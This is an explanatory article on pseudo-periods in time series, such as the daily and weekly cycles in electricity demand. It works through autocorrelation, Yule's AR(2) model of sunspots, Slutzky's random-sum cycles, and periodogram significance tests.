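# Pseudo-periodicity in time series forecasting: how models use values from fixed intervals in the past

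## What is a pseudo-period?

A pseudo-period is an interval at which values in a time series are strongly correlated but do not repeat exactly. Hourly electricity demand has two clear pseudo-periods, a day (24 hours) and a week (168 hours). Demand at nine on a Tuesday morning is usually close, but not identical, to demand at nine on Monday and at nine the Tuesday before. These patterns also appear in totals for the whole United States. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hourly electricity consumption varies throughout the day and across seasons* (2020) reports that load is generally highest in summer, with a peak in the afternoon. CleanTechnica's *Hourly Electric Grid Monitor for USA* (2022) adds that winter days typically have one peak in the morning and another in the evening, and that demand is lower on weekends than on weekdays.

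Hourly demand is a *time series*, a sequence of measurements ordered in time. The *lag* between two values is the number of steps between them, so the values at nine o'clock on Monday and nine o'clock on Tuesday are at lag 24. They also share a *phase*, or position within the period, which here is the hour of the day. A forecasting model takes a stretch of past values, called its *history* or look-back window, and predicts a number of future values, called the *forecast horizon*.

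### Measuring resemblance

The usual measure of how far a series resembles its own past is autocorrelation, the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by $k$ steps. For $n$ values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the standard formula is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t-k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

Each product in the numerator is positive when both values lie on the same side of the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Dividing by the sum of squares keeps the result between −1 and 1.

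An invented town reads its meter four times a day, at night and in the morning, afternoon and evening. Over three days the readings are 2, 6, 8, 4, then 3, 5, 9, 3, then 1, 6, 8, 5. Their mean is 5, and the deviations from the mean are −3, 1, 3, −1, then −2, 0, 4, −2, then −4, 1, 3, 0. The squared deviations sum to 70. For lag 4, which is one day, we multiply each deviation by the one four places later and add the products: 6 + 0 + 12 + 2 + 8 + 0 + 12 + 0 = 40. So $r_4$ is 40/70, or about 0.57. The same procedure at other lags gives the following values.

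| Lag (steps) | Sum of products | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −54 | −0.77 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 22 | 0.31 |

The days are more alike than 0.57 implies, because at lag 4 the numerator has only eight products while the denominator has twelve squares. Even three identical days would give only 8/12, or 0.67. At lag 8 they would give 0.33, and the town's 0.31 is close to that. In a series of thousands of values, this shrinkage hardly matters at short lags.

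A single number per lag makes most sense when the relation between a value and its past does not change over time. Statisticians call a series *stationary* if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not depend on the date. Demand is not stationary, because its average is lower at four in the morning than at six in the evening. *8.1 Stationarity and differencing*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, points out that no series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is stationary.

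Strictly, then, hourly demand has no true autocorrelation for the formula to estimate. But the formula can be applied to any list of numbers, and the result is still informative. In *Introduction* (2002), the opening chapter of their time series textbook, Brockwell and Davis explain that typically a trend produces autocorrelations that die away slowly, while a strong periodic component produces autocorrelations that rise and fall with the same period. Their example is monthly sales of Australian red wine, which have both an upward trend and a peak every July.

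### The definition

*Position-based Content Attention for Time Series Forecasting with Sequence-to-sequence RNNs* (Cinar, Mirisaee and colleagues, 2017) defines pseudo-periods as intervals "at which there is a strong correlation, positive or negative," between values of the series. For forecasting, the paper redefines a pseudo-period as the difference in position between the output a model is predicting and a specific input. It uses this definition for a neural network that learns which lags matter.

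The second version makes it easier to see which past values a forecast can use. If the inputs are numbered 1 to $T$ and the outputs 1 to $T'$, output $i$ lies $T + i - j$ steps after input $j$. The latest input is number $T$, so this distance is at least $i$. A forecast of tomorrow's demand at nine can use today's demand at nine, but a forecast 30 hours ahead cannot use the value 24 hours before its target, because that hour has not happened yet. The model has to go back 48 hours instead. The history also has to be long enough to include the lag. For Polish electricity demand, recorded every two hours, Cinar and colleagues used 96 readings (eight days) to predict the next four (eight hours). A day is 12 steps in these data and a week is 84, so the history covers both.

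Forecasters often choose the lags themselves rather than learning them from data. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025), a study of demand in part of Texas, includes the loads from exactly 24 and 168 hours earlier among the model's inputs.

The definition sets no threshold for a "strong" correlation. Cinar and colleagues identify the daily and weekly pseudo-periods of Polish demand from a plot and state no threshold either. Significance tests are used to distinguish a real peak from one that arose by chance in the sample.

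### Periods, seasons and cycles

A function $s_t$ has an exact period $d$ if $s_{t-d} = s_t$ for every $t$, which is a stricter condition than having a pseudo-period. If demand had an exact period, we could forecast it by copying past values, and Cinar and colleagues remark that a network built to select one input and reuse it would be perfect for this. Measured series are noisy, so the output correlates with the input one pseudo-period earlier but does not match it exactly. The underlying average pattern can still have an exact period. Brockwell and Davis model monthly accidental deaths in the United States this way, as a repeating component of period 12 (highest in July, lowest in February) plus noise. People use "period" in this looser sense when they say hourly demand has a period of 24.

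*Seasonality* refers to the cause of a repeating pattern as well as its length. In *2.3 Time series patterns*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, a pattern is seasonal if its frequency is unchanging and tied to the calendar, and cyclic if it rises and falls with no fixed frequency. The business cycle, whose swings usually last at least two years, is the standard example of a cyclic pattern. Another example is the number of lynxes trapped each year around the Mackenzie River in Canada, which Shalizi (2015) prints in *Time Series*. The count climbed from 269 in 1821 to 5,943 in 1828 and had begun to fall a year later. It peaks roughly every ten years, but the calendar doesn't determine when.

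Seasons produce pseudo-periods, and cycles can too if their lengths do not vary too much. Seasons stay aligned with the calendar, so July values ten years apart still come from the same point in the seasonal pattern. Lynx cycles last nine, ten or eleven years, so the timing of their peaks drifts, and the correlation should be much weaker at a lag of 50 years than at ten. A series with cycles but no trend or season can even be stationary, because the timing of its peaks cannot be known before looking at the data.

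The term *quasi-periodic* has two meanings. In mathematics, a quasi-periodic function combines periodic parts whose periods have no common multiple. For example, the sum of a wave of period 1 and a wave of period √2 never repeats exactly. But a shift of 17 nearly reproduces it, because 17 is exactly 17 periods of the first wave and about 12.02 periods of the second. If the waves are equally large, the autocorrelation at that shift is about 0.996. Quasi-periodic functions can therefore have pseudo-periods, but they contain no noise and their whole future can be computed. Most series with pseudo-periods are not quasi-periodic in this sense.

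In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly, for patterns that recur at roughly regular intervals. They contrast a birthday, which returns every 365 days (leap years aside), with Mother's Day, whose date changes from year to year. In the United States, Mother's Day is the second Sunday in May, so two successive ones are either 364 or 371 days apart. A florist's model that forecasts Mother's Day by looking back exactly 365 days will miss the previous one every year. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues also use "periodicity" for loosely recurring patterns, so a reader has to check which sense is meant.

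### Hard cases

A sine wave with amplitude 1 and a period of 24 steps is a simple example. Over whole periods, the average product of the wave and a copy shifted by $h$ steps is $\frac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi h/24)$, and the average square of the wave is $\frac{1}{2}$. For a long series, the autocorrelation at lag $h$ is therefore $\cos(2\pi h/24)$. It equals 1 at lag 24 and −1 at lag 12, so under a literal reading of the definition, 12 is as good a pseudo-period as 24.

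This is odd but correct, because the value 12 steps ago completely determines the present one, which is the same number with the opposite sign. A method that can put a negative coefficient on a past value can use lag 12 as effectively as lag 24, but a method that copies the value at lag 12 will forecast the wave upside down. This also happens in series that are not sine waves. In the invented town, the correlation at half a day (−0.77) was stronger than at a full day. *2.8 Autocorrelation*, also from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, gives the real example of quarterly beer production, which has a strongly negative autocorrelation at a lag of two quarters. In real electricity demand, the correlation at 12 hours may be weak, or even positive, on winter days with a morning and an evening peak.

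The sine wave causes a worse problem. Suppose a correlation counts as "strong" if it is at least 0.8 or at most -0.8. Then lags 1, 2, 10 to 14, and 22 to 24 qualify, which is ten of the first 24. Nobody looking at the wave would say it had ten pseudo-periods. Most of these lags qualify only because a smooth curve changes little from one step to the next.

Take away the wave and keep the smoothness, and the difficulty is plainer still. Let each value be a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the one before, plus fresh noise:

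$$X_t = \phi X_{t-1} + Z_t$$

With $\phi$ between 0 and 1, this series wanders slowly around its mean without a regular cycle. Its autocorrelation at lag $h$ is $\phi^h$, because each extra step back multiplies the correlation by $\phi$. For $\phi = 0.95$, that gives 0.95 at lag 1, 0.90 at lag 2 and 0.29 at lag 24. Brockwell and Davis subtract a straight-line decline from the level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972, fit the same model to what remains, and estimate $\phi$ at 0.79. High years tend to follow high years. This persistence is enough for lag 1 to pass the test of strong correlation, although no pattern repeats. The model of Cinar and colleagues also allows lag 1, since its pseudo-period can be any length from 1 up to the length of the history.

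A more useful definition counts an interval as a pseudo-period if the autocorrelation there is strong and forms a *local peak*, meaning that it is larger in absolute value than at the lags just before and after. The wandering series then has no pseudo-period, since its autocorrelation falls with each successive lag. The sine wave still has two within its first 24 lags, at 12 and 24. To count only full periods, one can also require the peak to be positive, which leaves only 24.

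The condition works less well when persistence and repetition occur together, as they do in most real series. Suppose 90 per cent of a series' variance comes from the wandering process with $\phi = 0.95$ and 10 per cent from an independent wave of period 24. The autocorrelation is the weighted sum of the two, and it peaks at lag 22 (0.378), not at lag 24 (0.363), because the downward slope of the first part shifts the peak towards shorter lags. With hourly data, an analyst who took the peak as the period would make the daily cycle two hours too short. Peng warns in course notes (section *2.8 Autocorrelation*) that strong correlation at lags 1, 2, 3 and onwards usually points to a trend or seasonal effect still in the data, and advises removing it and plotting again.

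The refinement doesn't exclude multiples of a period either. In an example from *Short-Term Load Forecasting by Artificial Intelligent Technologies*, national demand at six in the evening each day is highly correlated with itself at lags that are multiples of seven days. Lags of 7, 14 and 21 days all reflect the same weekly rhythm, so counting them as one period requires a further rule, such as preferring the shortest.

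A local peak is a good test for repetition but a poor one for choosing a model's inputs, because lags that fail the test can still improve a forecast. For electricity demand in New England and London, *RNN(p) for Power Consumption Forecasting* (2022) computes the partial autocorrelation, which measures what a lag contributes after accounting for the shorter lags. It finds that demand depends separately on the load in the previous two hours and the load around 24 hours earlier. Only the second dependency is a pseudo-period in the narrower sense, but a model of the next hour's demand should also use the first.

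Autocorrelation also misses some relationships, whichever peaks one picks, because it measures only how well a straight line relates two values. Shalizi simulates a series in which each value is $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the previous value, and adds a little measurement noise. The next value depends almost entirely on the last, yet the correlation between them is close to zero. Low and high values of $x$ both lead to low successors, and middling values lead to high ones, so the best straight line through the points is flat. Shalizi notes that autocorrelation contains everything one needs for *linear* prediction. A neural network can also learn nonlinear relationships, so it might use an interval that doesn't stand out in the autocorrelation plot.

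Autocorrelation also averages over phases. The figure for lag 24 pools midnight with midnight, noon with noon and so on, which hides any differences between hours in how strongly one day correlates with the next. *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025) correlates Nordic electricity prices at every hour of one day with those at every hour of the day before. For the first hour after midnight, the previous day's prices from noon onwards are more informative than its price at that same hour. A similar pattern holds for the first six hours of the day. The best predictor of the price just after midnight is therefore often a price from a few hours earlier, at a different phase.

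## Why do time series repeat themselves?

A time series can repeat because it follows an external cycle, or because the system that produces it tends to oscillate by itself. Hourly electricity demand follows a daily cycle because people get up, work and go to bed at much the same hours every day. Sunspot numbers rise and fall about every eleven years, apparently without an external cycle driving them. Both series have pseudo-periods, and the two kinds of repetition can look alike on a short plot, but they differ in how far back past values are useful for forecasting.

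### Outside clocks

Demand for ambulances at a large service in the United Kingdom closely follows human routines. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, averages this demand from 2016 to 2019 by hour and day of the week. Demand falls between midnight and early morning, climbs until the evening and then falls again. The chapter attributes this to people driving, working and hiking more during the day. Demand is high on Mondays and low on Sundays, but from midnight to five it is higher on Saturdays and Sundays than on other days. Friday and Saturday evenings are also busier. A forecast for 3 a.m. on Monday that copied the value from 24 hours earlier would therefore usually be too high, and the value from a week (168 hours) earlier would be a better guide.

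Time affects the series only through what people do, so a forecaster who can measure that activity may not need the lagged values. In the chapter's example, a firm runs a promotion every two weeks. Giving the model the promotion dates is simpler than having it find a two-week cycle in the sales.

Much of the rhythm in server load comes from people. In serverless computing, customers upload small programs called functions, and a cloud provider runs each one when triggered by an event such as a web request or a timer. *Serverless in the Wild* (2020) finds daily and weekly waves in the load on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on top of a constant baseline of about half of all function runs. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (2024), a study of Huawei's cloud, finds that the daily rhythm in total load comes mainly from users, with timers contributing little. Huawei allocated about 30 per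 cent more pods (the units in which functions run) on weekdays than at weekends, and a holiday period barely affected the timer-triggered functions.

A timer can be regular and still produce no daily cycle. For example, a timer that fires every five minutes adds exactly twelve runs to every hour, so its hourly count is constant.

Random arrivals can produce a daily cycle if their average rate rises and falls with the day. *Priority-Aware Scheduler for Serverless Functions Provision and Load Balancing* (2026) finds that 45 per cent of web-triggered functions on Azure fit a Poisson process, in which runs arrive at random. *How Does It Function?* (2023) finds periodicity even in the combined load of Huawei's least popular functions.

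The share of scheduled work may be growing. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (2026) reports that timers triggered 28 per cent of functions in a 2019 Azure dataset and 42 per cent in a 2025 Huawei one, although some of that gap may reflect differences between the two companies' customers. The paper argues that providers can increasingly plan for load instead of predicting it. A provider that already has the timers' schedules doesn't need to infer them from past load.

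### A pendulum pelted with peas

In the 1920s, statisticians who looked for periods in a series usually assumed exact waves with random errors on top. Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, saw no reason to make this the default. He imagined boys pelting a pendulum with peas from one side or the other while a device records its position almost without error. Each hit changes the swing and therefore every later position, whereas a reading error would affect only one recorded value. Yule called reading errors "superposed fluctuations" and the effects of the peas "disturbances". Under disturbances the graph stays surprisingly smooth, but the height and timing of the swings keep changing.

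An undisturbed swing with a period of $P$ steps obeys

$$u_t = 2\cos\theta \; u_{t-1} - u_{t-2}, \qquad \theta = 2\pi/P$$

This follows from the identity $\sin(a+\theta) + \sin(a-\theta) = 2\cos\theta \sin a$. Two successive positions are therefore enough to compute all later ones. Yule set $P$ to 10, added a random shock at every step by throwing four dice, and calculated 300 terms. Individual waves lasted from 8.57 to 11.29 steps. The first fifteen waves averaged 10.185 steps and the next fifteen averaged 9.850. When he analysed four successive parts of the series separately, the phase of the ten-step wave differed between them by up to 58 degrees, about a sixth of a period.

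The sunspot record looked to Yule like this experiment. He took the yearly numbers for 1749 to 1924 and regressed each one on the two before it. Writing $x_t$ for the deviation from the mean, he obtained

$$x_t = 1.34254\,x_{t-1} - 0.65504\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is a *second-order autoregression*, or AR(2), a regression of a series on its own last two values. The shock $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the current value that the last two don't predict, and it accounts for about 20 per cent of the variance. The coefficient on $u_{t-2}$ is −1 for the undisturbed pendulum and −0.655 for the sunspots. The difference acts like friction, so the swings would die out without new shocks.

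### The length of a cycle and how fast it fades

The same algebra works for any AR(2) with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. To find its autocorrelations, we multiply both sides of the equation by $x_{t-h}$, take averages and divide by the variance. The new shock is uncorrelated with the past, so its term vanishes for $h \geq 1$:

$$\rho(h) = \phi_1\,\rho(h-1) + \phi_2\,\rho(h-2)$$

Trying $\rho(h) = z^h$ gives $z^2 = \phi_1 z + \phi_2$. If $\phi_1^2 + 4\phi_2$ is negative, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, $r(\cos\theta \pm i\sin\theta)$. Their product is $r^2$, which must equal $-\phi_2$, and their sum is $2r\cos\theta$, which must equal $\phi_1$. Therefore

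$$r = \sqrt{-\phi_2}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\phi_1}{2\sqrt{-\phi_2}}$$

Raising $z$ to the power $h$ multiplies its angle by $h$ and turns $r$ into $r^h$. The autocorrelation is then a fading wave, a result that the course chapter *Autoregressive Models* also derives:

$$\rho(h) = r^h\,\frac{\cos(h\theta - b)}{\cos b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the coefficients and shifts the wave slightly. One full turn takes $2\pi/\theta$ steps, so the average cycle length is

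$$P = \frac{2\pi}{\arccos\!\left(\dfrac{\phi_1}{2\sqrt{-\phi_2}}\right)}$$

Each step multiplies the height of the wave by the *damping factor* $r = \sqrt{-\phi_2}$. After a full cycle of $P$ steps, the cosine returns to its starting value, so the correlation is $r^P$.

With Yule's coefficients rounded to 1.34 and −0.65, the damping factor is 0.806. The cosine of the angle is 1.34/1.612, or 0.831, so the angle is 0.590 radians and the cycle length is 10.65 steps. The correlation is $0.806^{10.65}$, or about 0.10, one cycle back and 0.01 two cycles back. Yule's unrounded coefficients give a cycle length of 10.60 years and a correlation of 0.106 one cycle back.

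The table compares these autocorrelations with those of the sunspot numbers. Yule calculated the sunspot figures for lags 1 to 5, and the lag 11 figure comes from applying the formula to the yearly numbers in his paper.

| Lag (years) | AR(2) with 1.34 and −0.65 | Sunspots, 1749–1924 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| 5 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
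| 11 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first two rows agree because the fit depends on them. By lag 11 the real correlation is about five times the model's, so Yule's equation makes the cycle fade much too fast. Errors in the sunspot counts may partly explain this. When Yule smoothed the counts to reduce such errors, the coefficients became 1.515 and −0.802, the cycle lengthened to 11.16 years, and a swing kept 29 per cent of its size after a full cycle. But he suspected that the smoothing had changed the shape of the waves.

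The estimated cycle length also depends on the formula. *Detecting Periodicity of a General Stationary Time Series via AR(2)-Model Fitting* (Kreiss, Maouris and Paparoditis, 2025) fits the same model to sunspots from 1700 to 2020 and gets $\phi_1 = 1.386$ and $\phi_2 = -0.691$. With these coefficients, the cycle-length formula above gives 10.7 years. The paper reports 11.24 years because it uses the frequency at which the fitted model has the most variance, whose cosine is $\phi_1(1-\phi_2)/(-4\phi_2)$. The two results converge as $\phi_2$ approaches −1 and the damping disappears.

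### Waves from random numbers

In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937; first published in Russian in 1927) produced cycles from random numbers, without an oscillating system such as a pendulum. He took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and added them ten at a time, first digits 1 to 10, then 2 to 11, and so on. The digits are independent, but neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. Sums $h$ places apart share $10-h$ digits and have a correlation of $1 - h/10$, which reaches zero at lag 10.

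A graph of these sums rises and falls in waves. Slutzky plotted part of it alongside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two look very similar. He could choose which part to show, so the match proves little about the English economy, but it does show that such waves can arise without a regular cause. *The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) reports that the economist Simon Kuznets drew this conclusion about business cycles in 1929.

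If a pseudo-period requires a local peak in the autocorrelation, the ten-digit sums have no pseudo-period, because their autocorrelation only falls as the lag increases. The sums do rise and fall in waves, but the distance between crests is too irregular to produce a peak at any one lag.

More elaborate sums produce steadier waves. Repeatedly adding neighbouring values removes fast fluctuations, while taking differences between neighbours removes slow drifts, so doing both leaves a narrow band of frequencies in between. Slutzky proved that if the numbers of summations and differencings both grow in a fixed ratio, any stretch of a given length comes as close as one likes to a sine wave. With nine summations for every differencing, the wave's period approaches 9.8 steps. Yet stretches far enough apart follow sine waves with unrelated heights and phases. In a series he made by summing the lottery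 digits ten at a time and then summing the results in the same way, Slutzky found a wave that kept roughly the same length for six periods. Anyone who had seen only those six periods might well have concluded that the series had a fixed period, which is why tests for periodicity have to allow for correlated noise.

Yule's equation is also a sum of random causes. Repeatedly replacing each past value with its own equation turns $x_t$ into a weighted sum of all the shocks so far. For the rounded coefficients, the weights are 1, 1.34, 1.15, 0.66, 0.15, −0.24 and so on, forming a wave that fades as the shocks get older. Mahon and Davies quote the economist Knut Wicksell, who compared the economy to a rocking horse hit with a club. The horse rocks in its own rhythm even though the blows are irregular.

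### Does the Sun keep time?

The timing of many cycles can show whether a series follows a fixed timetable, which the shape of a few cycles cannot. If the solar cycle followed a timetable (some researchers have suggested that the motions of the planets set one), a late cycle would tend to be followed by a short one, and timing errors would not build up. Without a timetable, each cycle starts wherever the last one ended, so the errors accumulate. If cycle lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of one year, the standard deviation of the timing after 25 cycles is $\sqrt{25}$, or five years, which is nearly half a cycle.

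*No evidence for synchronization of the solar cycle by a "clock"* (Weisshaar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a clock keeps the solar cycle in time, using 28 cycles from the sunspot record and 84 reconstructed from radioactive carbon in tree rings. Both sets favoured a phase that wanders at random. The sunspot data excluded a clock at the 95 per cent level, and the tree-ring data did so at well over 99 per cent. The tree-ring record, which runs from 976 to 1888, may have missed a cycle, but *Long-term modulation of solar cycles* (2023) reports that inserting a possible lost cycle did not change the result. Yule was therefore probably right about the kind of process, even though the oscillations in his equation fade too quickly.

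### Which past values help a forecast?

The simplest way to use a pseudo-period is to copy the value from one cycle earlier. For a stationary series with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ at that distance, the mean squared error of copying is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Always predicting the mean gives an error of $\sigma^2$, so copying beats the mean only if the correlation is above 0.5.

Suppose an exact daily pattern accounts for 80 per cent of the variance $\sigma^2$ of a series, and independent noise for the rest. The correlation between values one day apart is 0.8, and it is the same for values a hundred days apart because the pattern repeats exactly. Copying yesterday's value gives a mean squared error of $0.4\sigma^2$. Averaging the values at the same hour on ten earlier days reduces the noise in the prediction and cuts the error to $0.22\sigma^2$. The minimum is $0.20\sigma^2$,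 the variance of the noise in the value being predicted. Old data help as long as people's routines stay the same.

In a series that follows the rounded version of Yule's equation, copying the value from one cycle back gives an error of about $1.8\sigma^2$, far worse than predicting the mean. Predicting the next step from the last two values reduces the error to about $0.20\sigma^2$, and adding older values can't reduce it further.

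To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds each forecast back into the equation. If this year's value is 50 above the mean and last year's was 30 above, the next three forecasts are 47.5, 31.2 and 10.9 above the mean. The forecasts reach a low of 16 below the mean after six years. Eleven years ahead, the forecast is only 5 above the mean, because in the model most of today's swing has died out by then, and the shocks that will replace it can't be predicted.

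The actual sunspots are less clear-cut. Their correlation at eleven years is about 0.50, so copying the value from eleven years ago is roughly as good as predicting the mean. When Yule added lags 3, 4 and 5 to a one-year forecast, the unexplained variance fell only from 19.5 to 19.3 per cent. He called further terms a waste of time, but he did not test any near lag 11, where the correlation rises again.

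Many series combine a regular cycle with shocks whose effects last for a while. For example, a sudden freeze might raise ambulance demand above its usual daily pattern for several hours. To forecast the next hour, a model then needs values from the same hour on many earlier days to estimate the daily pattern, and values from the last few hours to estimate the effect of the freeze. Seasonal ARIMA models have separate terms for these two sets of values.

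## How are repeat intervals found, and how is chance ruled out?

Analysts usually look for repeat intervals with two plots. A *correlogram* shows the autocorrelation at each lag, and a *periodogram* shows the share of the variance explained by waves of each length. Pure noise also produces peaks in both plots, so forecasters need to test a peak before relying on it.

### Reading a correlogram

An analyst first removes any trend, because a trend raises the autocorrelation at every short lag. Suppose a slow rise accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in a long record of hourly demand, and a daily wave accounts for the rest. The autocorrelation then varies only between about 0.8 at lag 12 and 1.0 at lag 24. After the analyst subtracts the rise, the autocorrelation varies between −1 and 1. *RobustPeriod* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2020) calls detrending a key step for this reason.

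The next step is to plot the autocorrelations up to at least twice the longest period of interest and look for local peaks. A period also produces peaks at its multiples, which can hide a longer period. Suppose the time of day accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in demand, and lower demand on Saturdays and Sundays for the other 30 per cent. The autocorrelations at lags of one to seven days are then 0.79, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.79 and 1.00. Seven days is a multiple of one day, but its peak is higher than those at six and eight days, so the week is a separate period, which a rule that kept only the shortest lag would miss.

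### What a lag adds by itself

To find the partial autocorrelation at lag $k$, which leaves out what shorter lags pass on, we regress the series on its last $k$ values and take the coefficient on the oldest one. At lag 2 this gives

$$\alpha(2) = \frac{\rho(2) - \rho(1)^2}{1 - \rho(1)^2}$$

In the wandering series with $\phi = 0.95$, the autocorrelation at lag 2 is $0.95^2$, or 0.90, so the numerator is zero. The value two steps back resembles the present one only because both resemble the value in between, so a model that has the latest value gains nothing from the older one.

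The AR(2) model that Kreiss and colleagues fitted to sunspot counts implies autocorrelations of 0.82 at one year and 0.445 at two. The partial autocorrelation at two years is (0.445 − 0.672)/(1 − 0.672), or −0.69, where 0.672 is 0.82 squared. It is negative because, for a given count last year, a lower count the year before means that the count was rising, so it tends to be higher this year.

Partial autocorrelation doesn't always remove the multiples of a period. Suppose demand at nine in the morning has a correlation of 0.8 between any two days, because the days share a fixed pattern with independent noise added. The partial autocorrelations at one, two and three days are then 0.80, 0.44 and 0.31. Each extra morning still improves the prediction because averaging over more mornings reduces the noise.

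### Schuster's periodogram

In the late nineteenth century, several researchers reported that the Earth's magnetism, thunderstorms and air pressure followed a period of about 26 days, which they linked to the Sun's rotation. In 1898 Schuster, in *On the Investigation of Hidden Periodicities*, objected that nobody had properly asked whether chance could produce the same results. To answer that question, he proposed the periodogram, which he named by analogy with the spectrum of light.

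The method compares the series with waves that complete a whole number of cycles in the record. For $n$ values and a wave with $j$ cycles, whose period is $n/j$, the version that Pollock, in *The Fourier Decomposition of a Time Series*, gives is

$$I_j = \frac{2}{n}\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})\cos\frac{2\pi j t}{n}\right)^2 + \left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})\sin\frac{2\pi j t}{n}\right)^2\right]$$

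Each sum is large if the series rises and falls with the wave. Using both a cosine and a sine lets the wave start at any phase.

The invented town's twelve readings cover three days, so the daily wave has $j = 3$. The cosine sum is −5 and the sine sum is −19, which gives $I_3 = (25 + 361)/6$, or 64.3. The squared deviations add up to 70, so a single daily wave accounts for 92 per cent of the variance.

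Schuster also checked the evidence for the 26-day period, including Hornstein's report that air pressure varied most strongly at 26 days. He found that this result depended on one very high and one very low figure on neighbouring days. When he calculated the waves for the five periods Hornstein had tried, the 26-day wave was the smallest. He thought the evidence from magnetism and thunderstorms was better but still unsettled.

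### Multiples, harmonics and resolution

Pollock shows that the periodogram is a Fourier transform of the autocovariances (autocorrelations before division by the variance). The periodogram and correlogram therefore contain the same information, but false candidates tend to be too short in the periodogram and too long in the correlogram. For example, a daily pattern that isn't a pure sine wave produces periodogram peaks at 24 hours and at *harmonics* such as 12, 8 and 6 hours, while its correlogram has peaks at 24, 48 and 72 hours.

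The periodogram is better at separating several waves. In Pollock's example, two waves with periods of 24 and 29 days almost completely describe the brightness of a variable star. The periodogram was less useful for European wheat prices, where the one William Beveridge made in the 1920s had so many peaks that one could pick out at least twenty periods.

The periodogram is coarse at long periods. With 1,000 hourly values, the waves nearest to a day have periods of 23.8 and 24.4 hours, but those nearest to a week have periods of 142.9, 166.7 and 200 hours. The correlogram has a value at every whole lag, although its peaks at long lags can be broad and are based on fewer pairs of values. A record of 1,008 hours, exactly six weeks, gives a periodogram that includes periods of exactly a day and a week.

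The same coarseness affects estimates of the sunspot cycle. Kreiss and colleagues had 321 yearly values, and the highest peak was at 321/29, or 11.07 years. The nearest periods on the grid are 10.70 and 11.46 years. Their AR(2) estimate of 11.24 years isn't restricted to this grid.

In their 2025 paper, Kreiss and colleagues also prove that a fitted AR(2) finds the position of a peak in the *spectrum* if the peak is sharp enough, even when the series follows some other process. The spectrum of a stationary series is the theoretical counterpart of the periodogram, with the chance variation averaged out. In their setting, where the peak sharpens as the record length $n$ grows, the error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ and at best almost as fast as $n^{-2/3}$. The error from using the highest point of the periodogram can shrink faster, at almost $1/n$, but that estimate has no distribution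 theory from which to calculate a confidence interval. They conjecture that the AR(2) estimate may have such a theory.

The AR(2) method suits cycles that a system generates itself, but it can fail on a fixed daily wave with added noise. For example, if the wave accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, the hourly autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2 are 0.773 and 0.693. These give fitted coefficients of 0.59 and 0.24, which describe a series with no cycle. The periodogram and correlogram are safer for daily and weekly patterns.

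### How high can a chance peak be?

In *white noise*, the values are independent, so the true autocorrelation is zero at every lag. Autocorrelations calculated from $n$ values still scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Analysts therefore draw a 95 per cent band at $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$, which is about ±0.14 for 200 values.

At that error rate, the autocorrelations at about 5 of 100 lags will fall outside the band by chance. For lags 1 to 100 of a 200-value series, the number is nearer 2 or 3, because the standard formula shrinks autocorrelations at long lags. Someone who chose lag 24 before looking at the data can use the ±0.14 band, but picking the lag with the highest autocorrelation out of 100 requires a band of about ±0.25 to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent.

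The periodogram has the same problem. Schuster calculated that in white noise the amplitude of a wave exceeds $k$ times the average amplitude with probability $e^{-\pi k^2/4}$. He applied this to a claim, based on 20 trial periods, that sunspots have several periods between 28 and 36 days. The largest amplitude was 20.8 and the average was 12.7, a ratio of 1.64. His formula gives each wave a 12 per cent chance of reaching that ratio, so two or three of the 20 should reach it without any real period.

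Ronald Fisher's test, from 1929, allows for this search by asking how large the *largest* peak would be by chance. Its statistic $g$ is the largest periodogram value divided by the sum of them all. For $m$ waves in white noise with a normal distribution,

$$P(g \geq g_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{\lfloor 1/g_0 \rfloor} (-1)^{k-1}\binom{m}{k}(1-kg_0)^{m-1}$$

When the probability is small, the first term, $m(1-g_0)^{m-1}$, is nearly equal to it. A series of 200 values has 99 waves to test (the fastest wave has no sine part, so the test leaves it out). The largest must account for about 7.4 per cent of the variance to be significant at the 5 per cent level, over seven times the average share. A wave chosen in advance would need to account for only about three times the average share.

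For the invented town, $m = 5$ and $g = 0.92$, so the probability is about $5 \times 0.077^4$, or 0.0002. That is very small for three days of data, but its reliability depends on the assumption of white noise.

### Noise with a memory

Schuster warned that his probabilities did not apply to air pressure, because one day of high pressure tends to follow another. Noise in which neighboring values are alike has more power in slow waves than in fast ones, and astronomers call it *red noise*. In theory, the wandering series with $\phi = 0.95$, which is an example, has about 16 times as much power at a period of 100 steps as the average over all waves. With 200 values, any power above roughly seven times the average is significant under Fisher's test, so the test will often detect a long period in a series that has none.

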